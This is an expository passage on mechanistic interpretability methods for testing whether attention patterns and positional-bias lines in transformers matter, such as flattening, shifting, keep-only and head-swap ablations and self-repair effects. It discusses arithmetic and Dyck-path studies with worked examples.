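A low-rank approximation preserves vertical lines better than sharp diagonals. A matrix of vertical lines has identical rows, so one rank-1 matrix reproduces it exactly. A matrix with a single sharp diagonal has a different row for every query, so reproducing it exactly takes as many rank-1 matrices as it has rows. The method left heads in SwinV2-B unchanged if their biases were not low-rank, so the experiment could not test whether the model needs a sharp diagonal.

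### Flattening only the visible line

Replacing each cell on the line with the average of the other cells in its row tests whether the model relies on the line itself. In the reversal matrix from the discussion of R², the first row is (−2, −1, 3) and the line passes through the 3. The replacement changes the row to (−2, −1, −1.5). If the content terms are equal, the third key's share of attention falls from 98 to 31 per cent, while the ratio between the other two keys' shares stays the same.

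If accuracy falls, the next step is to check whether any change of similar size would have lowered it. A suitable control is to flatten a parallel line with the same number of cells, or to change randomly chosen cells by the same amount.

One random control may not be enough. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compares removing selected heads with removing the same number of random heads from each layer. In the language model Pythia 1B, removing one random set had an unexpectedly large effect. Tests with eight more sets showed that the size of the effect depended heavily on which heads were removed. The paper describes one random set as adequate if its effect is small, but recommends at least five if the effect is large or in an unexpected direction.

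### Removing a whole head

Many models have no bias table to edit, so researchers remove the head's entire output instead. *Deconstructing Positional Information* does this for a six-layer transformer with rotary encoding. The model reads a sequence containing two special words and must classify the distance between them. Zeroing the output of one head in the first layer lowered accuracy by about 60 per cent, while removing other heads made almost no difference. No such head appeared when the task was to count special words, which doesn't depend on their position.

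Removing a head takes away its content processing as well as its positional preference, so this result alone does not show that position mattered. A second experiment addresses this by applying rotary encoding to only some of the heads. Accuracy on the distance task stayed close to its best level when just one or two heads had rotary encoding.

The concentration in one head also depends on the model's design. A model that combined rotary and position-free attention in each head reached 88 per cent accuracy on the distance task, compared with 93 per cent for the ordinary rotary model, and no single head was indispensable. A model with T5-style biases failed the task completely, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about bias plots.

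Ablation can also show which of many similar-looking heads are important. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found 190 heads in the language model Llemma 7B with at least part of a "staircase", a diagonal pattern that links corresponding digits in addition problems. Removing two of them reduced accuracy on four-digit addition from 87 to 30 per cent. The model still responded in its usual format, so it had not broken down generally. Kruthoff used the staircase to narrow the search, but had to test pairs of heads to find these two.

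### Shifting the line by one position

Moving the line is more informative than removing it because the researcher can predict which wrong answer should appear. Removing the line can make the answer wrong in many ways.

In 0123+0748, which the model answers as 1780, the lines are i + j = 5 for the first number and i + j = 10 for the second. Suppose a researcher moves the second line one column to the left, to i + j = 9, in every head that has it. At step 1, these heads then attend to the 4 at position 8 instead of the 8 at position 9.

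| Step | First number | Second number, original line | Second number, shifted line | Correct output | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | + | 0 | none |

The model should answer as if it were adding 123 and 74, so its first three digits should be 7, 9 and 1. At step 4, the shifted line reaches the plus sign, and it is unclear what the model would do. Three random digits would match the prediction only once in 1,000 problems, so a few dozen problems are enough to tell this error from general damage.

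The model should write 9 at step 2 only if the carry also depends on the shifted line, which pairs 3 with 4 and so produces no carry. If another part of the model still computes the carry from 3 and 8, step 2 becomes 2 + 7 + 1 = 10, and the model writes a 0. The test could therefore help locate the source of the carry. A problem with no carries in either case, such as 0123+0142, is easier to start with. The first three digits the model writes should change from 5, 6, 2 to 7, 3, 1.

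A failed prediction is harder to interpret. The encoder may have marked the 4 as a tens digit, so the decoder does not treat it as a units digit even when a head attends to it at step 1. Other heads may still read the original digits.

The plain arithmetic transformer has no bias matrix to shift, but the researcher can add a correction to its scores. If C is a head's row-centred average score matrix and C′ is the same matrix with the line moved, adding C′ − C to the scores replaces the old preference with the new one. This would test the original model directly, unlike training a new model with the extracted biases.

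Kruthoff's two-layer transformers add three-digit numbers, and one head in the second layer usually matters more than the other. Without that head, the models still added every necessary carry but also added some unnecessary ones. In problems with no carries, the hundreds digit was correct 52 per cent of the time and one too high the other 48 per cent. Removing the final feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, had the opposite effect. In problems with a carry only into the hundreds, the hundreds digit was one too low 86 per cent of the time. Together, these errors suggest that the head helps determine where a carry belongs and the feed-forward block adds it.

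### Keeping the line and deleting the rest

The opposite of flattening the line is to keep it and flatten everything else. In the reversal example, the row (−2, −1, 3) becomes (−1.5, −1.5, 3), which keeps the line's lead over the other keys but removes the difference between them. Replacing the other cells with minus infinity is a harsher test because it forces all the attention onto the line, even if the original head spread some elsewhere.

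The results of the two tests are most useful together:

| | Accuracy survives with only the line | Accuracy falls with only the line |
|---|---|---|
| **Flattening the line lowers accuracy** | The model relies on the line and needs little else from the bias | The model needs the line and other parts of the bias |
| **Flattening the line has little effect** | The line is enough, but the model has a substitute | Neither test shows that the line matters |

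Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) ran a keep-only test on a larger part of a model in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*. They had identified 48 of the 152 components in a five-digit addition model as useful. Each component was an attention head or feed-forward block at one token position. They kept these 48 and replaced the output of every other component with its average. The model retained 94 per cent of its original accuracy, but retained none when they kept 48 random components instead.

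The same test also showed that their account was incomplete. In a model that both adds and subtracts six-digit numbers, the chosen components retained only about half of the accuracy on subtractions with positive answers, and less on those with negative answers. Restoring about ten attention heads raised both to at least 94 per cent. The researchers had missed these heads' role because removing any one of them made little difference.

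### Swapping biases between heads

Swapping the biases of two heads in the same layer tests whether it matters which head uses which bias, because the layer keeps the same set of matrices. In the arithmetic study's multiplication figure, head 4 attends to the single digit, while most of the others attend to the long number. If each head's value and output weights suit the digits it attends to, swapping head 4's bias with that of a head that attends to the long number should cause errors.

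Two heads that both read the second number in an addition problem should be easier to swap than two heads that read different numbers. If swapping a first-number head with a second-number head also has no effect, the model needs both lines but does not depend on which head has which. This is plausible for addition because the order of the numbers does not matter.

Swapping everything that belongs to two heads, including their query, key, value and output weights, is also a way to check for programming errors. The swap only renumbers the heads, so the model's output should stay exactly the same.

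### Repeating the tests over training runs

Retraining the same architecture with different random starting values can produce different heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* for 26 small language-model designs, most of which they trained 50 times. Head 3 in one model need not correspond to head 3 in another, so they compared each head with every head in the same layer of the other model and kept the best match. They measured similarity as the cosine similarity of the attention weights, averaged over 100 prompts.

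In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Similarity was lower for longer prompts. In deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to be more important than other heads in the same layer.

A similarity of 0.70 also means less than it seems to. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads usually have some similarity. With three keys, a head that always attends to one of them and a head that attends to all three equally have a similarity of 0.58.

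Repeating the training shows whether a line in the bias plot is typical of the architecture and task. It is best to repeat the interventions as well, because a line may appear in every run but matter in only some of them, or it may move to a different head while the model continues to rely on it.

### Why removal can mislead

A small drop in accuracy does not prove that a head is unimportant, because other parts of the model may make up for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which a later attention layer appears to take over when researchers remove an earlier one.

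*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation using the score the model gives the correct next token. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to this score, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. A researcher who looked only at the drop would underestimate the head's contribution by more than half.

This looks like an emergency response, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation. They studied how language models judge statements to be true or false. In each of four models, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal for the correct verdict. The researchers varied this signal from its normal strength (λ = 1) through zero to its reverse (λ = −1), and measured how much later components supported the verdict. For most of these components,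 the contribution was close to a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

A component with an own contribution of 1 and a γ of −3 contributes 1 − 3 = −2 in the intact model, so it opposes the correct verdict. Without the signal, it contributes 1. The component follows the same rule in both cases, even though it appears to be compensating for the loss. Of the 81 components that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these slopes were negative.

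It is useful to test a line in a bias plot at several strengths. Multiplying the line by 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 shows whether the effect grows steadily or appears only when the line is nearly gone. Small reductions also keep the model closer to its normal operation.

If five heads read the second number, flattening the line in one of them may have no effect because the other four still supply the digits. The researcher therefore has to flatten the line in all five together. Quirke and colleagues found redundant heads in the six-digit model that both adds and subtracts. Swapping the outputs of a whole group of heads between two subtraction problems changed the answer digit as predicted, while swapping those of any single head had almost no effect. In the eight-digit version, a single head performed the group's function. The content term may also favour the same positions as the bias, so the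 preference may remain after the bias is removed.

Removing the bias can also exaggerate a head's importance. A sharply focused head that loses its bias may average many value vectors and pass on a blend that later layers never received in training. The resulting errors may come from this unfamiliar input, not from the loss of the particular digit. Shuffling the bias values within each row can reduce this problem. The bias then favors the wrong positions just as strongly, and the head's output stays closer to what it produced in training.

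The choice of replacement can change the result considerably. Quirke and colleagues' five-digit model retained 94 per cent of its accuracy when they replaced the unwanted components' outputs with averages, but 62 per cent when they used outputs from other problems.

### Different attention patterns, same task

Even a well-tested pattern may reveal little about how other models solve the task. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) provide the strongest evidence for this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on sequences of correctly nested brackets. After "[", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is "]".

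An obvious way to predict a closing bracket is to attend to the last unmatched open bracket, and earlier researchers had found heads that seemed to do this. Wen and colleagues trained each model design from 40 random starting points. All the models predicted the closing bracket with at least 97 per cent accuracy, but their second-layer attention varied widely and usually did not follow the expected pattern.

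They also proved that uniform attention is enough. Suppose the first layer marks each bracket with its type and depth, and the value vectors of matching opening and closing brackets cancel. When the second layer averages the value vectors of a matched pair of round brackets and an unmatched opening square bracket, the round brackets cancel and the square bracket remains. The model then has the information it needs, even though its attention map is flat. In their experiments, models with attention fixed to be uniform were over 99 per cent accurate.

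To measure how much the learned patterns differed, Wen and colleagues added up the squared differences between the attention weights of two models on a sequence of 16 brackets. The average was 2.20 with position encoding and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random attention patterns.

This comparison exaggerates the variation, because the random patterns spread their attention over many keys and so do not differ much from one another. Two heads that always focused on different keys would differ by 2 in every row. A total of 2.2, spread evenly over the rows, corresponds to moving about a quarter of the attention in each row from one key to another. That is enough to change how a plot looks, but the trained models' attention could have differed more.

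The variation also depended on the design. When Wen and colleagues restricted the first layer's output to the type and depth of each bracket, one version had an average difference of only 0.24. Other versions of this design, and different learning rates, still produced varied patterns.

The objection mainly concerns the fourth claim. Wen and colleagues object to concluding that a model uses a certain method just because one part of it looks right. They accept that interpretable patterns can appear, and they see no conflict with detailed studies of how a particular model works. Researchers can still measure a bias and test whether a particular model relies on it.

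Quirke and colleagues provide a partial answer by looking for steps of a calculation instead of a particular attention map. They trained 46 models to add, subtract or do both. In all 27 accurate models that could add, they found components for the same steps, such as adding a pair of digits and working out whether the sum produces a carry. Different heads performed these steps in different models, and the number of spare heads also varied, so models can share a method even if their individual heads do not match.

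This is also weaker than a complete account of each model. The researchers searched only for components that fitted the proposed algorithm, and they confirmed in detail how the carry works in only four models. They could not show that any single head selects the digit that determines the carry. Their evidence covers addition and subtraction and does not rule out the variety that Wen and colleagues found with brackets.

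### From cross-attention to a proved algorithm

*Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Huang, Jackson and Lee, 2026) used cross-attention patterns more successfully on a closely related problem. It studied Dyck paths, which have equal numbers of up and down steps and never go below their starting level. They correspond to correctly nested sequences of brackets, with up steps as opening brackets and down steps as closing ones. The zeta map is a known rule that turns each Dyck path into another of the same length.

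They trained a transformer with one encoder layer, one decoder layer and one head to apply the zeta map to paths of 26 steps. It reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy over repeated runs. In its cross-attention maps, the decoder first attends to the highest parts of the path. It gives no attention to up steps, and it often moves one position to the right along a series of down steps, which forms a triangular pattern.

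Huang and colleagues then tested some of these observations. Blocking attention to all up steps barely reduced accuracy. They also trained a linear model to read the height of the path from the encoder's output at each position, and it was right 84 per cent of the time. This suggests that the encoder supplies heights that the decoder can use.

From these clues, the researchers wrote an explicit algorithm, the scaffolding map. It starts at the highest peaks and works down one level at a time. At each level, it reads any new peaks and continues outward from the positions it has already read, to the left along up steps and to the right along down steps. It writes the steps it finds in order from right to left. For the path up, up, down, up, down, down, it works as follows:

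| Level | Positions read | Steps written |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 2 | up, up |
| 1 | 5, 3, 1 | down, down, up |
| 0 | 6 | down |

The output is up, up, down, down, up, down. Huang and colleagues proved that the algorithm gives the same result as the zeta map for paths of every length, apart from the direction of reading. The proof does not depend on the transformer, so the algorithm would be correct even if they had misread the attention maps.

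The proof does not show that the transformer uses this algorithm. The scaffolding map uses both up steps and down steps, but the decoder gives no cross-attention to up steps. The blocking test is also weak evidence, because removing positions that already receive no attention should change little under any explanation. A stronger test would be to move the attention one place along a series of down steps and predict the resulting error. Huang and colleagues describe the transformer's method as a "fuzzy" version of the algorithm, and note that even small models trained from different starting values may reach different internal solutions.
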